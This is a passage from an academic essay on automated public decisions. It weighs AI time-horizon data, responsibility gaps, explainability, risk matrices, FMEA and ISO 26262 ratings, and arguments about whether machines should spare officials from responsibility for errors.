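On the logistic curve, the model fails at one-hour tasks more than twice as often as the constant rate predicts. But that curve is uncertain too. METR (2026) warned in March that it is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, and that for recent models reasonable alternatives could raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The times people take on the tasks are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into 62 or 12.

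Ord has since abandoned the view that the failure rate is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao argues that the curves can't show this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If some tasks are nearly impossible and others easy, the long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be easy ones. Average success then falls slowly with length, even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising.

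Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models had to carry out either a certain number of steps or twice as many. The models did worse on the same first steps when those steps were part of the longer task. Zhao estimates that the largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in which the models had to look things up. So the chance of getting a step right can depend on how much else the model has to keep track of, and multiplying the success rates of separate steps may make a long task look easier than it is.

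How long a task takes is only a rough measure of its complexity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute ones. Difficulty rose much more between 30 minutes and five hours than between three minutes and 30, though both are tenfold increases. An official might also need longer to check Marta's payslips, if there were enough of them, than to assess Jonas's hardship.

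A more serious limitation is that METR's time-horizon tasks have clear criteria for success, so they can involve many steps and interacting facts but little conflict between values. METR has begun to test judgment separately. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an official needs an hour to decide Jonas's claim, we can't conclude that a machine with a 27-hour horizon would decide it correctly 97% of the time.

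### When complexity excuses

Complexity can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because responsibility requires knowledge. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a person who decides with the help of an AI system often needs to know the system's reasons to be responsible for the decision.

Baum and colleagues imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who uses an automated system to choose between job applicants. It recommends rejecting April because she is a Black woman. Herbert follows the recommendation, and he has good reason to trust the system because an independent body has accredited it. On Baum and colleagues' version of the epistemic condition, people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant descriptions. A woman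 who flips a light switch and electrocutes her neighbour through an unforeseeable fault knows that she is turning on the light, but not that she is electrocuting anyone. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. He is therefore responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination, which is what April has most reason to resent.

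Baum and colleagues argue against shifting the blame to others, such as the system's developers or buyers, because these people often couldn't have foreseen the particular recommendation and may have built or bought the least biased system possible. They would rather keep Herbert in charge and give him an explanation of the recommendation. If he sees that the system relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he may notice that the college is historically Black and that most people in her neighbourhood are Black.

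In a second version of the case, Herbert has already read the applications and put April among the best three, but the system leaves her out. It may be biased against her, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's own reasons are good but not conclusive, and he can't tell which explanation is true, so Baum and colleagues think his choice will be arbitrary either way. A recommendation is pointless if it only confirms what he would have done anyway, and if it contradicts him, he no longer knows what he is doing. To get out of this dilemma, he needs to know which facts the system relied on and how much weight it gave them.

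"Arbitrary" seems too strong. Herbert could interview April again, or defer to the system if its record is much better than his, as the radiologist in Lang and colleagues' case did. Baum and colleagues accept that a track record can help, but point out that it may be hard to tell whether anyone has picked the best applicant. Herbert also knows that such systems can have hidden biases. He may therefore be responsible for taking the risk of discriminating against April, even if he isn't responsible for discriminating.

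Herbert can't see the machine's reasons because it is opaque, but this gives him an excuse only because the decision is also complex. An official can check a recommendation to refuse Marta by looking at Marta's payslip, without needing the machine's reasons. To check a recommendation to refuse Jonas, the official has to judge the whole claim herself, and if she then disagrees, she still won't know whether she or the machine is mistaken.

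Baum and colleagues use "responsible" mainly to mean open to blame or praise. They add that access to the system's reasons would make Herbert answerable too, because he could then cite the considerations he took to justify his decision. Without those reasons, he can say little more than that he followed an accredited system. An official who weighed Jonas's claim without a machine may not deserve blame for misjudging a difficult case, but she can say what she thought of his savings and why. So complexity can weaken the case for blaming a human decision-maker while leaving her well able to answer for the decision.

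It is less clear whether a machine can give reasons. Baum and colleagues use "reasons" loosely, to mean whatever information led to the recommendation. For an opaque system, they suggest building a simpler model that gives much the same recommendations in similar cases, and attributing reasons to that model. They note that people's explanations of their own actions are often simplifications too. But if the opaque system used April's postcode and the simpler model left it out, Herbert would be confident that he wasn't discriminating when he was, and the misleading explanation could give him a better excuse than no explanation would.

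### Who decides how to weigh the reasons

Even from an accurate list of reasons, Jonas can't tell who decided that savings should count for so much. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, offers a way to look for that person by distinguishing original decisions, which require independent thinking, from derivative ones, which implement decisions that someone has already made. A sport's governing body makes an original decision when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when he applies them. She admits that many decisions are a mixture of the two.

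If a derivative decision turns out badly, whoever made the original decision is often responsible. In Alrawashdeh's example, a hospital nurse follows guidelines that give a young woman with chest pain a low priority, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse. If the guidelines were as good as they could be, perhaps nobody is responsible. Alrawashdeh concludes that computers may make derivative decisions if a person is willing to take responsibility for them, but should not make original ones, because a computer isn't a moral agent and nobody could be held responsible. She holds this view even if computers make fewer mistakes, so her objection, like Jonas's question, doesn't depend on the probability of error.

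The distinction between derivative and original decisions corresponds more closely to the conflict of values than to complexity. A tax calculation can be extremely complicated and still wholly derivative, while setting an income limit at 1,600 euros is an original decision even though it takes one line. Marta's claim called for a derivative decision. Jonas's claim requires some original thinking. It looks derivative because the law mentions hardship, but the law doesn't settle how to weigh a brother's needs against a boiler.

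Alrawashdeh's account has a gap when a machine misapplies a rule. Responsibility traces back to the rule-maker only if the rule is applied correctly. If a machine misreads Marta's income, it hasn't applied the limit correctly, and nobody who set the limit wanted that result. Alrawashdeh's argument therefore doesn't guarantee that someone is responsible for derivative decisions, though Marta may not need much more than a correction. Alrawashdeh also goes too far in suggesting that people can't claim to have been wronged when a computer harms them. The people from whom Robodebt demanded money had a complaint against the government, whatever software it used.

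A ministry could make Jonas's claim derivative by writing a rule, for example that hardship exists whenever rent and debts exceed half of a household's income. A machine could apply that rule, and a minister could explain why it leaves out disabled brothers. The rule would be wrong for some unusual households, but someone would have decided how to weigh the considerations and could give their reasons.

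If the ministry instead trains a system on thousands of past decisions, the weights come from patterns in what many officials did, and perhaps nobody ever chose them. The minister can explain why she bought the system but not why savings outweigh a brother's needs. This complexity makes an answer more necessary for Jonas, because the values conflict, and harder to give, because nobody resolved that conflict for a reason they can now defend. A long calculation is also harder to explain, but once someone has found the mistake, there is much less left for anyone to answer for.

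## Combining the three factors

Mainz and colleagues give no rule for combining badness, probability and complexity. We need no rule when one decision exceeds another on every count, but often the factors disagree, as they do for these three automated decisions:

| Decision | Harm of an error (h) | Error probability (p) | Expected harm (p × h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | 50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Benefit refusal | 2,000 | 0.02 | 40 |
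| Organ allocation | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 |

The harms are in euros, with a patient's death set at one million only to make the arithmetic possible. The organ allocation ranks first by badness, the fine by probability, and the refusal by the product of the two.

### Four rules

The most familiar rule is expected harm:

score = p × h

Combining the three factors ranks the refusal well ahead of the organ allocation, with the fine last. If we put the price of a death above four million euros, the organ allocation would come first.

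One could instead add the factors up, giving each a weight:

score = a × h + b × p

Harms here run to a million while probabilities never exceed one, so we have to bring them onto a common scale before adding them. If we divide each figure by the largest in its column and give each column a weight of one half, the organ allocation and the fine both score about 0.5, and the refusal scores about 0.1. A slightly larger weight on probability puts the fine first. No positive weights put the refusal first, although it has by far the largest expected harm, because this sum favours decisions that are extreme in one respect. If we add the logarithms of harm and probability instead, equal weights give the same ranking as the product, since log(p × h) = log p + log h. The ranking therefore depends on the scale as much as on the weights, and the idea of a critical decision doesn't determine either.

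A rule with thresholds sorts decisions without ranking them. For example:

a decision is critical if h ≥ 1,000 and p ≥ 0.01

If a decision must pass both thresholds to be critical, only the refusal qualifies. The organ allocation fails because its errors are too rare, which is an odd reason to say that a decision about someone's life is not critical. If passing either threshold is enough, all three decisions are critical, including the parking fine.

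Finally, we could rank by badness and use the other factors only to break ties. That puts the organ allocation first, then the refusal, then the fine. But two harms are hardly ever exactly equal, so probability would almost never matter. A decision that costs someone 2,001 euros once in a million cases would outrank one that costs someone 2,000 euros half the time. We could avoid this by sorting harms into broad bands, say below 100 euros, from 100 to 10,000, and above 10,000. Probability would then decide the order within a band, but two nearly equal harms on either side of a boundary would still be ranked by badness alone.

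### Preventing errors and answering for them

Expected harm is a good guide to spending on safety. Suppose a second check costs three euros per decision and catches half of all errors. It prevents 2.50 euros of expected harm per parking fine, 20 per refusal and 5 per organ allocation, so it is worth buying for refusals and organ allocations but not for fines. Strictly, a government should compare how much harm each euro would prevent. If nobody knows how to make refusals more accurate, the money should go to organ allocations, even though their expected harm is smaller.

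Answering for an error is different, because nobody can do it until the error has happened, and by then it makes no difference to the victim how improbable it was. Let v(h) be the value of having someone answer for an error that does harm h. After the error, that value is simply v(h), which is greatest for the organ allocation as long as v grows with h. Beforehand, a government can only expect

p × v(h)

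from keeping someone answerable. If v grows in proportion to the harm, this gives the same ranking as expected harm. But if it levelled off at 10,000 euros, the organ allocation would score 0.1 and rank below the parking fine, which would still score 5. If it grew with the square of the harm, the organ allocation would come first by a wide margin. We can't settle the ranking without knowing the shape of v, and the surveys on explanation don't tell us that.

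A government should use p × v(h) if it pays for an official to judge every case, and v(h) if it pays only when someone complains. For complaints, it should therefore rank decisions by the badness of errors, regardless of their probability. The earlier prices were 20 euros for an official to judge a case and 200 euros for one to take up a complaint. If we generously assume that an answer is worth as much as the harm itself, an official should judge every case only where p × v(h) is more than 20 euros, which is true only of the refusal. Having someone answer complaints is worthwhile where v(h) is more than 200 euros, which is true of the refusal and the organ allocation. If an answer is worth only a tenth of the harm, no decision justifies having a person judge every case, and only the organ allocation clearly justifies having someone answer complaints.

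Few people would agree that having a person decide who gets an organ isn't worth 20 euros. One reason to disagree is that a person might also prevent mistakes, which the calculation leaves out. Another is that we shouldn't trust the figure of one error in 100,000. Suppose hospitals have made 10,000 allocations with this system and found no mistakes. By the usual 95% standard, that record is compatible with an error probability of up to about 3 in 10,000. The expected harm could then be as high as 300, far above that of the refusal. It would take about 300,000 flawless allocations to show that the probability is no higher than one in 100,000. Someone who sees only the product can't tell whether the probability comes from a long record or a guess.

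Multiplying probability by badness can obscure a rare catastrophe, even when the result is accurate. A decision that costs someone 100 euros in one case out of ten has an expected harm of 10, the same as the organ allocation. Over 100,000 cases, it costs 10,000 people 100 euros each, while the organ allocation kills one patient. The total harm is a million in both cases, and someone setting a safety budget may have reason to treat them alike. But the patient's family has a much stronger claim to an answer than anyone who lost 100 euros.

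Real data can have the same pattern. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) compiled figures on infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. They put the severity of HIV at 100,000 and its frequency among donors at one in a million, for a product of 0.1. The Epstein-Barr virus has a severity of only 100, but about 90% of donors carried it, for a product of 90. By this measure, Epstein-Barr is 900 times as great a risk as HIV. But a patient who got HIV from a transfusion has far more reason to ask who let it happen than one who got Epstein-Barr.

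### Where complexity belongs

It is tempting to add complexity as one more factor in the product:

score = p × h × c

Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1% of simple claims and 2% of hardship claims, because hardship is harder to judge, and each error costs 2,000 euros. The expected harms are 20 and 40. If we also rate the complexity of the simple claims at 1 and that of the hardship claims at 2, the scores become 20 and 80. The hardship claims now score four times as high for twice the expected harm, because we have counted complexity both directly and through the errors it causes. In general, if complexity raises the error probability from p₀ to p₀ × c, the score is

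p₀ × c × h × c = p₀ × h × c²

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, makes the underlying point about risk ratings of any kind. Two factors that are strongly correlated provide no more information than one of them alone, and if they always agreed, we could drop one. In the benefits office they don't always agree, so dropping complexity entirely would lose something. Jonas, the applicant whose savings the office weighed against his brother's needs, could ask for reasons even if the refusal was correct. That part of complexity doesn't work through errors, and so it shouldn't be multiplied by their probability. A better formula for the value of having someone answerable would be

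p × v(h) + r(k, h)

where k is how much the values in the decision conflict, and r is what it is worth to be able to ask for the reasons. If the office never made a mistake, p × v(h) would be zero, but r would not. Some double counting may remain, since the official who explains her reasoning to Jonas may answer for her mistake in the same conversation.

The value of asking for reasons also depends on what is at stake. A program that chooses the music for a café has thousands of options and customers whose tastes conflict, but the worst it can do is bore them for an hour. Hardly anyone needs the reasons for its choice, so r should be close to zero when h is, however large k is. A weighted sum with a separate term for complexity gets this wrong, because it would give the music program a high score for complexity alone.

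The badness of an error matters even when the decision is simple. Checking whether a donor's blood group is compatible with a patient's is about as simple as a decision can be, but a mistake can be fatal. If the factors were multiplied together, a complexity rating near zero would bring the result near zero despite that danger. So the factors do interact, but unevenly, since complexity matters much only when something bad is at stake.

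### Ratings that engineers multiplied

Engineers have long combined similar factors. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how often it occurs, and how likely it is to escape detection. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest numbers first.

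*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls this method "seriously flawed" from a technical point of view. One complaint is that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, with none between 900 and 1,000. Very different failures can also get the same number. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, but the first can kill someone if it gets past the inspectors, while the second can at worst annoy a customer slightly.

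The deeper problem is that the ratings are ranks. As Krisper explains, a rank tells us only that one thing comes before another, not by how much, so adding or multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. Suppose we rank our three decisions from 1 to 3 on each factor:

| Decision | Severity rank | Probability rank | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Benefit refusal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
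| Organ allocation | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The refusal comes first, and the fine and the organ allocation tie. But we could just as well label the severity ranks 1, 2 and 10, since that keeps them in the same order. The organ allocation would then score 10 and come first. Nothing about the decisions has changed, so the ranking depends on our choice of labels.

Multiplying ranks can also go wrong when everyone agrees on the labels. Krisper imagines a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales, the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, for a score of 6. The plane gets 4 and 1, for a score of 4. The car looks worse, though the plane leaks 200 litres a year. (Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week comes to only 26, which makes the misranking worse than he thought.)

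Krisper also objects to the detection rating, because a fault that is easier to detect gets a lower score even though the hazard is no less severe. Detection does matter to the benefits office, but the office can account for it by replacing p with the probability of an uncorrected error. That probability is a real quantity that can be multiplied, so the office doesn't need a separate rating.

The car industry has largely stopped multiplying scores for severity, occurrence and detection into a single risk priority number. According to Quality Digest, the old method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score. The American and German industry associations have since written a joint handbook, and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists among its changes that an "action priority" replaces the risk priority number. Teams look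 up this priority in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. This is close to ranking failures by badness and using the other factors to rank those of similar severity.

### Adding ratings, or using severity alone

Another standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic systems in cars and combines three ratings by adding them. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the scales. Severity runs from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from 0 to 4, is the probability of being in a situation where a malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from 0 to 3, is how hard it would be for the driver to keep control. According to Krisper, a total of 6 or less puts a hazard in the lowest class, and totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to levels A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. He describes the scales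 as logarithmic, so that each step stands for a multiple of the one before. Adding the ratings is therefore roughly equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

A zero on any scale overrides the sum. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* explains that an event rated 0 for severity, exposure or controllability drops out of the standard's safety process. This seems right for severity, since nobody needs to answer for a harmless error, such as a poor song choice in a café's playlist. It is riskier for controllability, where 0 means only "controllable in general", so a fatal hazard can drop out because an analyst expects most drivers to cope with it.

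*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) works through a case of this kind. A driver leaves the motorway on a tightly curved exit ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. The radar may not detect enough around the curve for the car to slow down safely, so the car could hit the one in front. The severity is 3, but the exposure is only 2 and the controllability is 0 or 1, which puts the hazard in the class that needs no special safety measures. The standard rates each hazard by its worst situation, so the final rating may be higher. Still, Van Eikema Hommes asks what evidence there is that drivers could control the car so easily. A benefits office could make the same mistake by assuming that everyone who is wrongly refused can appeal before the rent is due.

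Other industries leave probability out when they rate software. The aviation standard DO-178C uses only the severity of a malfunction's consequences, on the grounds that the likelihood of software errors, unlike that of random hardware failures, can't be quantified. The American military standard combines severity with how much control the software has. Van Eikema Hommes warns that software that shares control with people isn't necessarily safer than software in full control, since pilots have been confused about what a partly automatic system was doing. When no statistically valid probability exists, Van Eikema Hommes considers 100% the most conservative assumption, which amounts to using severity alone.

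By that rule, two systems for allocating organs would get the same rating even if one made a thousand times fewer mistakes. Using the rule to guide safety spending is wasteful if the error rates are well known. It suits answerability much better, because the family has the same claim to an answer whichever system made the mistake. However, the aviation standard uses severity to decide how carefully to develop software, so its rule doesn't directly support a claim about who should answer for errors.

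### A matrix that ranks risks backwards

Many organisations avoid arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such a matrix can lead to worse decisions than tossing a coin.

Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example, a matrix with only four cells. Severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, and we can split both in the middle. A hazard that is low on both scales counts as low risk, one that is high on both counts as high risk, and one that is high on only one counts as medium. Now suppose that the worse a hazard is, the rarer it is, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity. Here are five such hazards:

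| Severity | Frequency | Colour of the cell | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every medium risk in the table is smaller than every low one, and the same is true of all hazards on this line. A medium hazard has a severity below 0.25 or above 0.5, so the product of its severity and probability is always below 0.125. A low hazard has a severity between those values, and its product is always at least 0.125. Someone who used the matrix to choose the greater of a medium and a low risk on this line would therefore always choose the smaller one.

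The example depends on bad errors being rare, as they should be wherever people follow Rudner's advice. Our examples of the fine, the refusal and the organ allocation have the same pattern.

Better colouring can remove the worst mistakes but not all of them. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. Hazards with the same expected harm lie on a curve, but the cells of a matrix have straight sides, so the curve passes through several cells. Cox therefore required only that every risk in a red cell be greater than every risk in a green one, that a small change not turn green directly into red, and that the red and green cells be coloured consistently. With three colours, only one pattern for a three-by-three matrix meets these requirements. Every cell with the lowest severity or the lowest probability is green, the cell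 with the highest severity and the highest probability is red, and the other three are yellow.

The most severe and least probable errors therefore get the same colour as trivial ones. The organ allocation would be green. Cox's conditions require this because the matrix is supposed to reproduce expected harm, and the cells in the bottom row include probabilities down to zero. An office can make the cell for rare deaths red, but then it can't read the colours as expected harm. That limitation would be acceptable for deciding who should answer for errors.

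Few people who draw matrices seem to have thought this through. The petroleum engineers' magazine JPT reports that most of the papers examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones, for instance. But the damage may often be limited. In the Canadian blood data, the matrix put none of the twelve infections in the wrong order, even though severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. Vatanpour and colleagues found a misranking only after generating additional data points from a fitted curve. But they also found that the green cells covered risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. They advise keeping risk matrices but using them only to inform decisions.

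### Responsibility as a cost of using AI

A recent economic model puts responsibility itself into the sum. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, ask when an organisation should give a task to an AI agent instead of an employee. They count the extent to which the organisation is held responsible among the possible costs of a failure, along with its probability, its size and how visible the error is. In the model itself, the cost of using AI is

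direct cost + λ × (ω₁ × reliability risk + ω₂ × compliance risk + ω₃ × reputational risk)

Compliance risk is exposure to regulators and courts, and reputational risk is public backlash and lost trust. The weights ω vary with the kind of task, and λ is how sensitive the organisation is to risk. Employees also have a risk term, for things like errors and absence. The organisation saves money by choosing the AI agent whenever the agent's total is lower than the employee's.

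Suppose an official costs 20 euros per claim, including the risk of her errors, and a machine costs 5. If the risk term adds 18 euros to the machine's cost, the official is cheaper. If a new law protects the office from lawsuits and the risk term falls to 8 euros, the machine is cheaper. Its errors are as bad and as frequent as before, and applicants have the same right to an answer. The office would save money in the same way if the machine's errors became harder to notice. Banerjee and colleagues take the weights and the risks as given, so an organisation that used the model would also have to avoid counting one scandal three times, as an unreliable result, a legal problem and a loss of trust.

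## The case against putting a person behind the riskiest decisions

Being responsible for a bad decision can seriously harm a person, and Mainz and colleagues think that a government should consider this before it puts people in charge of decisions that often go wrong. A more practical objection is that the person an organisation names as responsible may have had too little influence on the decision to answer for it, which makes her a scapegoat.

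### Why wrongdoing may be bad for the wrongdoer

The argument of Mainz and colleagues for the machine in the benefits office has four premises:

1. The officials and the machine make the same errors, so either option leaves about the same number of people without money they are owed.
2. If the officials decide, some of them will be responsible for wronging an applicant.
3. If the machine decides, nobody will be fully responsible for those errors.
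4. Being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer.

So choosing the officials has all the bad results of choosing the machine, and one more. That gives the government a pro tanto reason to choose the machine, though Mainz and colleagues accept that other reasons may outweigh it in most real cases.

The fourth premise comes from the philosopher Victor Tadros, who thinks responsibility for wrongdoing can be bad in two ways. It is derivatively bad when it has bad consequences for the wrongdoer. She may lose her job and her friends, have to pay compensation, or feel guilty for years. These things are bad for her even if she deserves them. We impose some of them anyway, because punishment deters people and expresses blame. But if we regret imposing them, we have a reason to arrange things so that fewer people do wrong.

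Responsibility for wrongdoing is non-derivatively bad if it makes a person's life worse even when it has no further consequences. The claim that it is bad in this way is much more controversial than the claim that it is bad because of its consequences. Mainz and colleagues defend it with an example adapted from Tadros. You learn that your daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital with equally severe injuries. One of them wrongfully attacked the other, who only defended herself, but you don't know which. Mainz and colleagues think you should hope that Anna wasn't the attacker.

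You might hope that Anna didn't start the fight because she would be punished if she had. So they add that the camera footage is unusable, neither woman remembers the fight, and nobody will ever know who started it. You would still hope that it wasn't Anna, perhaps because you fear that a violent character will get her into trouble later. So they suppose that both women died and that only you ever find the forensic evidence. They say you should still hope that Anna did nothing wrong, though this hope can no longer be explained by any consequence for her.

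Most parents would surely hope so, but perhaps not only because they care how well Anna's life went. A parent may also want to have raised a decent person, or to be able to mourn her without shame. The example also involves a deliberate attack. If you learned instead that Anna had once misread a digit on someone's form while working in a benefits office, you would probably feel sorry for the applicant, but you would hardly conclude that Anna's life had gone worse. The argument therefore seems much stronger for malice and recklessness than for honest mistakes, which are most of the errors a decent office makes.

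Retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, may reply that the government needn't protect them from suffering. Mainz and colleagues answer that there is a limit to how much suffering people deserve. They imagine officials who have inadequate or misleading information through no fault of their own. Such officials would deserve little suffering, but it could still be very bad for them to be responsible for leaving poor people without money.

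This example doesn't quite work, because an official misled by the evidence has an excuse and may not be responsible for any wrongdoing. A slightly careless official is a better example. She may deserve only a reprimand, but if the applicant loses her home as a result, the official may lose her career and never forgive herself.

### Four right decisions in ten

If it is bad to be responsible for a wrong decision, it may be equally good to be responsible for a right one. Letting a machine decide would then take away as much good as bad from the officials. Mainz and colleagues call this the symmetry objection and give two replies to it.

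Their first answer is that a wrong decision counts for more than a right one. Suppose you could either screen two job applications and get both right, or screen four, get three right, and reject the fourth candidate out of racial prejudice. If each right decision counts for +10 and each wrong one for −10, both options come to +20. Most people would still prefer the first, but much of that preference comes from the prejudice in the second. If the fourth decision were an honest mistake, it would be far less obvious that two right decisions are better than three right and one wrong.

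The second answer grants that right and wrong decisions are equally important. Suppose that officials and machine alike get only four decisions in ten right. The average value to an official of being responsible for a decision is then

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2

Nobody is responsible for the machine's decisions, so it scores 0, which is better than −2.

The sum is correct, but with equal weights for right and wrong decisions, the machine scores higher than the officials only if more than half of all decisions are wrong. The harm such a procedure does to applicants is a far better reason not to use it. The table gives the officials' score per decision for other error rates and other values of a right decision. A wrong decision always counts for −10, and the machine always scores 0.

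| Share of wrong decisions | Right decision worth 10 | Right decision worth 1 | Right decision worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | −5.6 | −6 |
| 20% | +6 | −1.2 | −2 |
| 3% | +9.4 | +0.67 | −0.3 |

For an office with a 3% error rate, a wrong decision would have to be more than 32 times as bad for an official as a right one is good before the machine became the better choice. That ratio isn't absurd. Reading one more payslip correctly doesn't noticeably improve an official's life, and Mainz and colleagues suggest that a right decision often matters mainly because it avoids a wrong one. But a surgeon or a judge may find much of her life's meaning in getting hard cases right, so the first column may be more accurate for her. Those hard cases are also the decisions that people most readily call critical.

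Mainz and colleagues also discuss an objection from paternalism. If a government replaced all doctors with machines to protect them from doing wrong, the doctors could complain that they never asked for this protection. Mainz and colleagues reply that this affects only what the government should do overall, and that having fewer people do wrong would still be an advantage of the machine. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument much less useful in practice. If a government automates for the sake of speed, the responsibility gap may be a small added benefit. If the officials know the risks and want the job, their own interest is a poor reason to take it from them.

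### The victim's claim and the official's interest

Mainz and colleagues say their reason to automate applies especially where the risk of wrongdoing is high. But they also say a high probability of errors is one of the things that make a decision critical, and that it's more important to have someone responsible for critical decisions. A high probability of errors therefore seems to be a reason both to have a responsible person and to have none.

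We can see why if we set v(h), the value of having someone answer for an error, against b(h), how bad it is for an official to be responsible for an error that does harm h. Leaving aside the value of right decisions, the expected value of having a responsible official is

p × (v(h) − b(h))

where p is the error probability. If the office makes twice as many mistakes, twice as many applicants want an answer and officials are responsible for twice as many wrongs. The difference between the two options doubles, but whichever was better before is still better. **So the error probability can't tell us whether the victim's claim outweighs the official's interest.** That depends on v and b.

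Some of what is bad for the official shouldn't count against the victim at all. A driver who injures someone can't excuse driving away by saying that he would have felt ashamed to stop. Similarly, an official's wish to avoid an unpleasant conversation counts for little once she has wronged an applicant. But the government chooses before anyone has done wrong, when its future officials have a legitimate interest in avoiding work that will probably make them wrongdoers. It can protect that interest without a machine, by giving them enough time for each claim and not punishing honest mistakes.

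As errors become more harmful, the victim's claim grows. Whether the official's interest in avoiding wrongdoing grows too depends on what makes wrongdoing bad for her. If it is bad because she was careless, the same careless misreading is equally bad for her whether it delays a small grant or makes a family lose its home, so the victim's claim will eventually outweigh her interest. If it is bad because of the harm she did, her interest also grows, as do the anger and the penalties she faces, and we can't say in general whether her interest or the victim's claim grows faster.

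Still, the victim usually seems to have the better case. An official can reduce her risk by taking care, but an applicant can do little to avoid a wrong refusal. Kiener also points out that the harm of an accident falls disproportionately on the victim. A right to demand an answer gives the victim an advantage over the person who caused it, which partly restores the balance between them.

If Kiener is right that people can owe an answer without being at fault, a government could have someone answer for its errors without making anyone a wrongdoer. This would still cause pain. Bernard Williams used the blameless lorry driver to illustrate "agent-regret", the sorrow of someone who wishes his own actions had not contributed to a tragic outcome. But it would avoid blame and punishment, as well as whatever is bad about wrongdoing in itself. The argument of Mainz and colleagues is therefore a much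 stronger reason to have fewer people to blame than to have fewer people who answer.

### Tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher gives a different reason to welcome some responsibility gaps. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can fully resolve, because one must give way. A physician who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, faces such a choice.

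Following Williams, Danaher thinks that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. If someone believes that he married on a Friday and then finds that the date was a Saturday, he simply gives up the first belief. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, and goes to Aruba, he may still regret missing New York. Similarly, if the physician saves the patient with more healthy years to gain, she may go on feeling that she failed the patient who died, even if she chose as well as anyone could. Danaher therefore thinks it would misdescribe her situation to say that she had no obligation to that patient.

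According to Danaher, people deal with tragic choices in three ways, each of which has a cost:

- They persuade themselves that the choice isn't tragic. This spares them distress, but only as long as they ignore the truth.
- They delegate the choice, as two farmers do when they ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Somebody else then has the burden, and people who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral decisions.
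- They make the choice and accept responsibility for it. This develops their moral agency, but others may blame them for a conflict that nobody could have resolved.

Delegating to a machine avoids some of the drawbacks of delegation, since the machine doesn't suffer. But we get this benefit only if we don't look for a person to hold responsible. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems we have good reason to think reliable. He also warns against delegating so much that people get out of practice.

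Danaher would disagree with Mainz and colleagues about some cases. Mainz and colleagues imagine two racists in a personnel department who reject black applicants. One enjoys it, and the other does it out of habit. Neither faces a dilemma or feels any burden, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them. Mainz and colleagues think a machine would improve both men's lives by ending their wrongdoing. But that is hard to see as an improvement if the machine goes on rejecting the same applicants, since the obvious reason to replace the men is that somebody else might treat the applicants fairly.

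One objection to Danaher is that whoever delegates a choice remains responsible for the result. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds this view. Suppose the managers of a hospital let a machine divide the budget between treatments, and the result is bad. They would have been responsible had they divided it themselves, and on this view using a machine doesn't change that. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the later decision isn't. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not they delegate it.

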